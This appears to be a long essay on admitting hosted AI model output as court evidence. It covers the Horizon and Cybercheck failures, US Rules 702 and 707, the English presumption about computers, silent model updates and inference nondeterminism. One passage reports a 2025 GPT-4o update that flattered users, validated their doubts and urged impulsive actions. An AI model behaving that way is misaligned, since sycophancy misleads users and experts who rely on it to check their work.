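The approach in *Miles* seems sensible for hosted models too. Programmers write DNA software line by line, so an expert can find a mistake by reading the code. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its billions of weights, and nobody can find a misreading of overlapping peaks by reading those. An expert would learn far more by running several hundred charts through the right snapshot, if the provider still offered it and its terms of use allowed the testing.

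### Horizon and the errors nobody disclosed

The worst known failure of this kind involved Horizon, an accounting system the Post Office in Britain used from 1999, though source code was not the deciding issue. A company that became part of Fujitsu built and ran the system. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, most of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

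In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the Post Office's contractor, could remotely insert or change transactions without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had long denied that such remote changes were possible. Fujitsu's support staff recorded faults in files that included a "known error log", which the Post Office resisted disclosing during the case. English courts presume that a computer works unless there is some reason for doubt, so the accused subpostmasters had needed Fujitsu's records to challenge the evidence against them.

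Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for Horizon data. Shortly before her trial, Post Office staff received a report of a bug that caused mismatches between receipts and payments at some branches, but nobody told the defence. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in several cases had known of bugs that his statements did not mention. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible, and it quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

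The subpostmasters could have raised serious doubt with a list of known faults and a log of who had changed what, both of which existed. For a hosted model, the equivalents would be the provider's internal fault reports and its record of changes to the system layer, which usually only the provider has.

### Cybercheck and the data nobody kept

Cybercheck shows the opposite problem, where there may be nothing left to disclose. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold the tool to American police forces, claiming that it searched publicly available online data and used machine learning to place a person's devices at a particular location and time. Cybercheck reports often gave an accuracy above 90 per cent, and the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified in murder trials in Ohio.

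In 2024, WIRED described Cybercheck reports that gave conclusions without the underlying data, which the company behind the tool said it did not keep. In one double-murder case in Akron, defence lawyers pointed out that the first report placed their client near the scene more than two weeks after the killings. A later report gave the correct date but left the time of day and the accuracy figure unchanged. Without the data, nobody outside the company could tell which report, if either, was based on something the software had found. Prosecutors in several cases withdrew Cybercheck evidence after defence lawyers pressed for the details behind it.

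Cybercheck's source code alone would not have let the defence test its results, because the data it used had not been saved. New Jersey could correct its breath tests only because the measurements were on the printed reports. A hosted model that searches the web has the same problem as Cybercheck unless the user saves what it retrieves.

### What to disclose about a hosted model

A useful disclosure about an output from a hosted model would contain:

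- the exact request, with any attached file and any standing instructions that the laboratory or police force had written
- the model's complete first answer, and any others it gave to the same request
- the date and time, the settings, the model name requested and the identifier the service returned
- the name of every company in the chain, so that the defence knows whom to subpoena
- any web pages or database records that the tool retrieved
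- the laboratory's validation results for that version, including failures, and the results of control charts run before and after the test
- the provider's published notices of changes and faults around that date, and the date on which it will retire the snapshot
- the name of the person who checked the answer, and what they checked it against
- while the snapshot is still running, a chance for the defence's expert to test it, or a set of reruns by the laboratory on terms both sides accept.

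Except for the last item, a laboratory could supply nearly all of this from its own files and the provider's website if it saved the request, the answer and the identifier at the time.

Prosecutors and police object to lists like this. In *Miles* the State argued that face search was only an investigative tool, which it would not mention at trial, and that a fixed list would ignore how quickly technology changes. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, complained that Miles was demanding source code for a tool that had played "only a minimal role". The objection about relevance is the weaker of the two, because the defence wants to find out whether the search steered detectives towards the wrong man. The state's Attorney General accepted that basic information about how police used the tool is much less burdensome to produce and more likely to matter.

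A force that drafts thousands of reports a year with AI cannot assemble such a file by hand for each one, and would need software to export it. Demands for more than this file are harder to justify. William Carlucci, a lawyer who submitted testimony to the federal evidence committee, called disclosure of a model's full training materials impractical because of their volume and confidentiality. Another witness, Robert Friedman, predicted disputes over scope and trade secrets that could derail cases in the weeks before trial. The list above leaves out training data and weights, which would tell most defence experts little about one chart.

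A protective order can keep a laboratory's prompts or a vendor's hidden instructions secret, as it did for the DNA software's source code in *Pickett*. It works less well for a provider's unpublished record of faults and changes, because the provider is not a party, it may be in another country, and a prosecutor can truthfully say that the State has never seen the record. Judges can still press the side that chose the tool by refusing to admit the output until the provider supplies the record. This doesn't work if the prosecutor uses the tool only for a lead and never offers its output as evidence.

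## Let the judge decide whether the output is reliable

A judge needs a legal ground to exclude an AI output. American and English courts already screen expert witnesses for reliability, and they can apply the same tests when an expert relies on a model. Software versions are not among the criteria, so a change of model matters only if it affects something the judge must decide anyway, such as the method's error rate. Most of the tests do not apply when no expert testifies, and American rule-makers have debated for three years whether to fill that gap.

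### How judges screen experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to examine an expert's method before the jury hears the opinion. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and whether specialists generally accept it. A 1999 decision extended this approach to experts who are not scientists.

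Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has expressly required the party to show that each point is "more likely than not" true. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the rule changed because many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as questions of weight.

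An unannounced model change can undermine an expert's case under this rule. If the laboratory tested the June model but the September model read the defendant's chart, the expert has not applied the tested method to the facts. A laboratory will also struggle to show that standards control the method if the provider can change it without notice. The party calling the expert has the burden of proof, so the defence can ask how the expert knows the model was the same. An unchanged model name is poor evidence if the service uses aliases. Results from control charts run that week are much better evidence, because they can show that the readings stayed the same even if the model changed.

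*Frye*, the general-acceptance test that New York, Illinois and some other states still follow, is less sensitive to updates because a field that accepts DNA-mixture software does not usually reconsider with each release. New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele in *Wakefield* even though the program had gone through 25 version numbers. The version can matter at a later stage, since California also requires that the examiner used correct scientific procedures in the particular case, and New York judges ask something similar before they admit the result. Few general-purpose hosted models would reach that stage, because no forensic field has accepted them for interpreting evidence.

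England and Wales have no statutory reliability test. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed one in 2011, but the government declined to legislate. Instead, Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires an expert's report to contain whatever the court needs to decide if the opinion is reliable enough to admit. A practice direction lists factors the judge may consider, including the quality of the data, the validity of the methods, and whether the expert has allowed for the margin of uncertainty and explained any departure from established practice. Changing an AI tool's model could affect all of these.

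Part 19 also requires a party to tell the other side about anything it knows of that might reasonably be thought to undermine its expert's opinion. A laboratory that read OpenAI's notice about the image bug would have to disclose it in any case where the bug could have affected a chart, while one that never reads changelogs would have nothing to disclose under this rule. This gives laboratories a reason not to look for changes. A judge could correct for that by asking every expert who used a hosted model whether and how they checked for changes around the date of the test.

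### When no expert testifies

Suppose a detective with no technical training tells a jury that she uploaded two photographs and the program reported a match. Rule 702 governs opinions from expert witnesses, and she has only repeated what appeared on her screen, without giving an opinion.

The hearsay rule does not help either, because under the federal rules it restricts only out-of-court statements made by a person. Furman's committee also thinks hearsay law is poorly suited to machine output because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with a program.

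That leaves authentication, the requirement that an item be what its proponent says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a result by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The standard of proof is low, because the judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could find the process accurate. Rule 902(13) lets a party supply a written certificate instead of a witness. A lenient judge might accept a technician's statement that the service has always given sensible readings, though she would not know whether the provider had changed the model the week before and the rule does not require her to find out.

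People disagree about how often this happens. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the US Department of Justice on the committee, said the problem has yet to materialise. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, said her colleagues already see such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from the output of an AI tool that reads the copy and infers who is connected to whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that under current law a judge could admit such AI output through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

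### The 2025 draft of Rule 707

In late 2024 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard that machine-learning systems were reaching a stage where no witness could explain how they work. Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member, said this put them beyond the traditional *Daubert* analysis without making them unreliable, which made him more confident that the courts needed a rule, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. The committee proposed one for public comment in May 2025, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025).

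The draft, Rule 707, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a human witness. The court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

By February 2026 the committee had 59 written comments. Three supported the draft outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* sets out the main argument in favour, that AI outputs often work like expert testimony, so a party should not escape the checks on human experts by offering the output alone. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that prosecutors and others were already offering AI output this way, especially in criminal cases.

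Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice (AAJ 2026), which represents claimants' lawyers, doubted that judges would confine the rule to machines that imitate human reasoning, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules intended. It noted that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of a simple scientific instrument, does not generate anything by machine. A witness at a January hearing urged the committee to write standards specifically for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt language meant for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules 2026).

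People on both sides worried that the rule might make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group, shared the committee's aim but wanted it to reject the rule. The foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) predicts that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, because setting out how to admit AI output without an expert could seem to invite lawyers to try. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is stronger, because a lawyer who offers AI output without an expert today has to meet only the low authentication standard.

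### The May 2026 redraft

The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, offered three new versions of Rule 707. One required an expert to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made the rule almost redundant with Rule 702. The members preferred the third, under which the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

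The redraft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines in words from a 2020 statute as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. It replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps. It also bars a party from introducing AI output at trial without first notifying its opponent.

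Notice would help most if it came while the version of the tool that produced the output was still running, because the defence could then ask for reruns. The redraft requires only "reasonable" notice that gives a "fair opportunity" to respond. A prosecutor could argue that four weeks before trial is enough, but by then the version may no longer be available.

Under the explanatory note to the redraft, judges should consider whether developers validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether the other side has had real access to it. They should also consider what records the system keeps, "what is deleted, and whether the output can be reproduced or audited". This last factor comes closest to covering versions and updates, which the note does not mention. Hosted models do badly on it because no one can reproduce an output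 from a retired snapshot, though someone can still audit it if the laboratory kept the request, the answer and the identifier.

Judges are supposed to weigh such considerations together. Since a repeatable output can still be wrong, failure on reproducibility should not end the matter.

Under the note's stricter standard for systems that nobody can explain, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown them to be reliable. A proponent can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with low error rates. Hosted language models are hard to explain in the note's sense, and their users know little about the training. A laboratory that wanted to rely on one would therefore depend heavily on its own tests.

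### Why the committee waited

All members agreed in May that the changes were large enough to need fresh public comment. The committee decided to hold the redraft until technical experts and practising lawyers had examined it at the autumn meeting, rather than publish it that summer. It wanted to learn how litigants prove that AI output is reliable and to settle whether the rule was needed. Members also wanted to consider the redraft together with a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings and images.

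That draft faced similar doubts. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The problems differ because a deepfake is a false record passed off as real, while Rule 707 concerns output known to come from a machine. But the two rules might have to share a definition of AI, which gave the committee a practical reason to handle them together.

The committee's 15 October meeting in Boston began with a panel on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the panel she did not believe science would find a way to detect AI images. Press reports such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) led with that warning. The result for Rule 707 is much less clear. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges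 Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project because of burdens on litigators and trouble defining AI, though this describes their mood rather than a vote. The committee's parent body, which must approve any draft before the public can comment on it, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

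In *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, Bloomberg Law calculated in May 2026 that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, even if the proposal were revived. Any snapshot that a laboratory uses now will probably be gone by then. Until a rule takes effect, individual judges and the states will decide how to assess whether the output is reliable.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

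The Justice Department would rather not have Rule 707, and thinks the existing rules give judges enough power. An expert who uses AI already has to satisfy Rule 702. Rule 611, which lets judges control how parties present evidence, allows them to require an expert when a party offers AI output without one. Judges can also exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury more than it helps. A new definition of AI might cover tools that courts have accepted for years, and lawyers would then spend days arguing about whether it covers a breath tester or a phone extraction.

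Recent experience gives this argument some support. In the Houston explosion trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the report by 3M's expert, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. They relied on ordinary discovery and questioning to make the claim.

But that case had an expert to question. The powers the Justice Department cites are discretionary, so one judge may require an expert and another may not. These powers also depend on someone objecting. A lawyer who doesn't know that a provider can replace a model overnight will not ask the judge to use Rule 611, whereas a rule that required notice and an explanation would bring the issue to everyone's attention.

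### The case for always requiring an expert

A stricter group of commenters wanted an expert to testify every time. A jury can judge how sure a witness is and how well the witness handles hard questions, but a printout looks the same whether or not it is right. The committee concedes this in its own note, which suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

An expert would also be useful on versions, because someone has to explain which snapshot ran, what the laboratory tested and what happened when the provider changed something, and the detective who ran the tool cannot. With a hosted model, though, a toxicologist can describe the laboratory's tests but not what the provider altered under the same identifier, and few providers would send an engineer to a drink-driving trial.

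The main objections to the strict rule are its cost and its unfairness to the party with less money. If independent studies show that a tool almost never errs in cases like the one at trial, a defendant who wants to use it should perhaps not have to hire someone to present the studies. The redraft's exception for exceptional circumstances answers this, provided that judges use it rarely. Roth suggested that an expert might sometimes explain the system in a sworn written statement, as experts already do in *Daubert* hearings. This would be cheaper, but the jury would still not see anyone cross-examined.

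### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he agrees that the present rules mostly work, but he says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a human friend had reached that conclusion, the hearsay rule would stop the officer from repeating it in court.

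This would not exclude every AI statement. Hearsay law has many exceptions, developed over centuries of deciding which second-hand statements to trust, and Bellin thinks they would sort AI evidence well. The committee would also not have to define reliability for machines. Furman's committee objects that cross-examination, the usual remedy for hearsay, is impossible here. But that can also be a reason to apply hearsay law. Courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the speaker, which is at least as true of a model as of an absent person.

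How the proposal would treat a model update depends on which exception a party used. The residual exception, for statements that fit no other category, requires the judge to find sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, so the party offering the output would have to account for the model's version. The business records exception instead admits a record that an organisation makes routinely unless the opponent shows a reason to distrust it. If that exception covered a hosted model's description in a laboratory's files, the defence would have to prove that the model had changed, using information that only the provider has. Legislators who adopted Bellin's idea would need to exclude such outputs from the business records exception or shift the burden to the party offering them.

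Classifying a model's output as a statement could also create a constitutional problem. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses by passing on an absent analyst's statements to the jury. That objection does not normally apply to a machine, and New York's highest court refused in *Wakefield* to treat software as a witness. Defence lawyers would surely raise it again if the rules classified output this way.

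### The English presumption about computers

The accused subpostmasters faced a presumption that a computer works unless there is reason to doubt it. That presumption replaced a stricter rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required a party relying on a computer's output to show that the machine was operating properly or that any fault had not affected the output. Courts applied section 69 leniently. In *R v Shepherd* (1993), for example, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills worked.

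The Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought that the section missed the main causes of error, such as people typing in the wrong data, and that computers had become too complex for anyone to certify with confidence. A party relying on a printout from someone else's computer might also be unable to prove anything about that computer. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the courts returned to an old presumption that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, were working properly at the time. If the other side produces evidence to the contrary, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked.

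As with Horizon, a company outside the case usually holds the fault records of a hosted model. A defendant can cite a published fault, such as OpenAI's image bug, as evidence that the system was not working properly, but cannot cite an update that the provider never announced. The presumption that the system was working properly therefore favours the party whose provider publishes least.

The presumption that equipment was in working order is also hard to apply to a language model. A traffic light either works or is broken, but a model that misreads two overlapping peaks may be running exactly as its developers intended, on working servers, and still be wrong one time in thirty. Proof that the model was in working order doesn't show how often it is wrong. Judges should therefore use the presumption only for its intended purpose, deciding whether the equipment had broken down.

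Where an expert relies on the model, Part 19 lets the judge examine the error rate, so the presumption does the most harm when no expert testifies. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 offers a little protection in those cases. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the statement must prove that the information was accurate. This requirement would cover a false detail in an officer's typed notes, but not one that the model invented.

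In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It was mainly interested in evidence that software generates, rather than evidence that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. Owens made much the same distinction in Washington. The consultation closed that April and did not commit the government to any reform. A return to section 69 would work poorly for hosted models, because a police force could not certify a provider's servers, just as it could not have certified Fujitsu's. A duty to produce test results and known faults would suit hosted models better.

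### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario has gone further than the federal committee in Washington, though only for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent draft rules on AI evidence to the attorney general. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected revised text in November.

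When a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. Evidence found to be undisclosed AI material is presumed inadmissible. This rule is aimed at deepfakes, but it could well apply to an expert's report if the expert hid a chatbot's role in it.

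Prompts were the hardest issue. Lauwers gave the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, and then asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity, which would produce a materially different answer. But a prompt may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and a party could claim that it is privileged. The draft does not force parties to disclose their prompts, but it does warn them, as Lauwers put it, that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence".

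This leaves the choice with the party that knows what the prompt contains, and a judge can draw the obvious conclusion if that party stays silent. Ranson, the expert in *Matter of Weber*, would have had nothing to disclose and a good chance of having the calculation excluded. The list is less well suited to hosted models. Their users cannot describe training data that the provider keeps secret, but they can easily record the version and the date, which Lauwers's summary does not single out. "The AI system used" could be read to include them, and the final text would be stronger if it said so.

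### A ruling on a withdrawn version

The following invented case shows how a judge might handle evidence from a software version that is no longer available. Someone in a moving car leaves a 40-second voicemail threat. In March, a police laboratory uploads the threat and a recording of the suspect's interview to a hosted speaker-comparison service. The service turns each voice into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It reports a likelihood ratio of 340, meaning it estimates that the similarity would be 340 times more probable if one person had made both recordings than if two people had. The provider withdraws that version of the service in September, and the federal trial begins in January.

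The laboratory pinned the version and saved the recordings, the request, the answer and the identifier. Before using the service, it had tested that version on 400 pairs of clear telephone calls by different people, and two scored above 100. It also tested 40 pairs of different speakers recorded in moving cars, and three scored above 100. In November it ran the voicemail through the replacement version and got 45.

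The laboratory's examiner testifies, so Rule 702 applies. The defence first argues that the result is unreliable because nobody can repeat it. The judge rejects this because Rule 702 requires the method to be reliable and the examiner to have applied it reliably, and the saved identifier ties the answer to the version that the laboratory tested. The defence replies that the provider might have changed something else behind the same identifier. The laboratory had run 20 reference recordings in the weeks before and after the test, and the scores had barely changed, so the judge finds it more likely than not that the system was the same. If the laboratory had used an alias and kept no identifier, she would have excluded the evidence at this point.

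The prosecutor then offers the new score of 45 as confirmation, since it also points to the suspect. The judge refuses to admit it because nobody has validated the replacement version, but she would let the defence ask the examiner about the new score. The drop from 340 to 45 on the same recordings gives a jury reason to doubt the precision of both versions, though it does not show which one was right.

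If the likelihood ratios are accurate, no more than one in 100 pairs of different speakers should score 100 or higher. Two in 400 did so in the clear calls, but three in 40, or 7.5 per cent, did so in the car recordings. If the true rate for car recordings were one in 100, a result this bad would occur less than once in a hundred such tests. The sample is also so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent. The examiner has reliable results for clear calls, but the threat came from a car, so the judge rules that the prosecution has not shown a reliable application of the method to the facts.

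The prosecutor asks for a month to test several hundred more car recordings. The judge might well agree if the software ran on the laboratory's own computers. But nobody can run the version that produced the 340, so more time would not help, and she excludes that result.

A New York court would first hold a *Frye* hearing on whether speech scientists accept the service for this purpose, and might never consider the car. An English judge would assess the same test results under the practice direction. The Forensic Science Regulator's Code does not yet cover speech analysis, so the judge would have no declaration of compliance to consult. The Court of Appeal was wary of this kind of evidence in *R v Flynn* (2008), where police officers claimed to recognise voices on a covert recording made in a van. The presumption about computers would not help, because the service had not broken down.

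If the prosecutor had called only the detective who uploaded the files, the judge would have had much less information under present federal rules. The detective could have testified that the service was widely used and had given good results before, and under Rule 901(b)(9) that might have been enough. The jury would then have heard the figure of 340 without learning about the 40 car recordings. Under the redrafted Rule 707, the prosecutor would have had to give notice and, in nearly every case, find an expert, whom the defence could have asked about the car recordings.

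## Whether a hosted model can be held still

Before the judge in that invented case considered the car recordings, the laboratory had to show that the service had not changed. The four views first disagree about whether anyone can guarantee this for a hosted model. Forensic regulators need the guarantee, but people who trust a saved draft and a signature can manage without it. Pinning gives users only part of the guarantee. A provider could keep nearly the whole service unchanged, and the cost of doing so has fallen sharply since 2025.

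### What can change behind a fixed name

An alias is the simplest case, because the provider changes the model behind it on purpose and usually announces the change. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten releases behind that name over nineteen months, and DeepSeek announced them in release notes.

A provider can also change a model's weights without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the chatbot kept the label GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version had answered them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025)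 pointed out that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already received five major updates since its launch.

Such an update matters most to people who use a chatbot to check their work, as Ranson did with Copilot. An expert who asked ChatGPT on 26 April whether a calculation was right may have received a "yes" that it would not have given a week earlier. A laboratory that had pinned one of the dated snapshots OpenAI offers through its programming interface would probably have been protected, because the update went to the custom model behind ChatGPT and not to those snapshots.

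Pinning gives less protection against edits to the system layer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three occasions in 2025 when someone changed the hidden instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. The layer can also differ between companies that offer the same model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. That could matter for police work, where transcripts often mention violence and drugs. *The name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a Google model, both of which reported the same version. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a "strict refusal" rule that did not appear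 in the logged instructions.

Providers also change their services by accident. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted text from two models for four days and from a third for nine. A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. Anthropic said that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool Claude Code, the company told Fortune (2026) that those problems also had specific technical causes, which it had documented and fixed.

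Faults of this kind are the hardest for a laboratory to catch, because the snapshot's name and weights stay the same and only some requests are affected. If a laboratory runs 20 reference charts, and each has an independent 16 per cent chance of hitting the fault, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will hit it. If each chart's chance is only 1 per cent, there is about an 80 per cent chance that none will. A chart that does hit the fault might still produce the right answer.

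Lower numerical precision is hard to detect from a model's text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open-weight models from that of lower-precision copies. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that lower precision does little to ordinary prose, but a small rise in misread decimal points, which would matter to a toxicologist, would not show in the style of the writing. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated the precision of each model it served.

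### Why identical requests get different answers

A hosted model can give different answers to identical requests even if the provider has changed nothing and the user has set the temperature to zero. At that setting the service always picks the most probable token (a word or piece of a word), so the answers should be the same, but in practice they often are not.

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the answer. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, 1,230 plus 4 makes 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The second 4 disappears in the same way, and the total is 1,230. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 makes 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

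A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes. To save time, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its chips may divide up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The clerk's request may therefore produce slightly different sums on a busy afternoon than late at night. These differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which is more probable, and the text that follows can then change too.

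*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a hosted model's answers to the same prompt can vary with the other requests its server receives. A server that received exactly the same set of requests from all its users would give the same answers again, but no user can see or control what the others send. Engineers had often blamed the chips, on the theory that thousands of calculations run at once and finish in an unpredictable order. The post shows that this explanation is mostly wrong, because the same matrix multiplication run a thousand times on one chip gives exactly the same result.

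He's team sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", a thousand times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct. The team counted different texts and did not measure how often such variation introduces an error.

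The team then rewrote the routines that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All thousand answers were then identical. To measure the slowdown, they asked a smaller model, running on a single chip, for a thousand answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The rewritten version took 55 seconds at first, and 42 after the team improved one routine, about 62 per cent longer than the standard software.

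Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, with a smaller average slowdown of 34 per cent. In one test, the normal mode gave 18 different outputs in 50 trials and the new mode gave one. The new mode also works when the model picks tokens at random, as long as the user fixes a seed. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging and for work that must be reproducible.

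That caution had a commercial reason. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when a single request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56 per cent. One laboratory's requirement would therefore slow the service for other customers. Engineers have since tried to avoid this. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape so that the server can keep its fast routines, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and shape of the batch for one protected request. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports that its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. The system was tested on two open-weight models running across several chips.

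Cost was a good reason for providers not to offer repeatable answers in 2025, but it is a much weaker one now. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model can already use these tools, and could probably satisfy the determinism rule in Europe's draft Annex 22. A customer of a hosted model has to wait for the provider to adopt them. Rewriting the routines is also not enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores partial results can alter the calculation too, as *Vosti* (2026) explains. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different chip or a new software version may change the result, so a provider that promised an exact replay would have to keep the old software and hardware as well as the old weights.

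### What outsiders can check

Since the service can change in so many ways, a laboratory would want proof that the model it tested in June is the one that read a chart in September. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much of that proof is public. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven that host models, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. Abraham and Bucknall fixed 29 questions before scoring, about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and added four for the hosts.

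The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere did slightly better than OpenAI as a percentage, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| What the public can find | Developers, out of nine |
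|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| Terms that allow outsiders to run benchmarks | 3 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

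The zero in the last row matters most for evidence. A service returns a model name with each answer, but the provider writes that name, and no outsider can check it against the weights, hidden instructions and filters that were running. Even the link between test results and the name a developer requests can be missing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers request snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not explain how the two sets of names correspond. Anthropic came closest to a complete record because it states that it tested the released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

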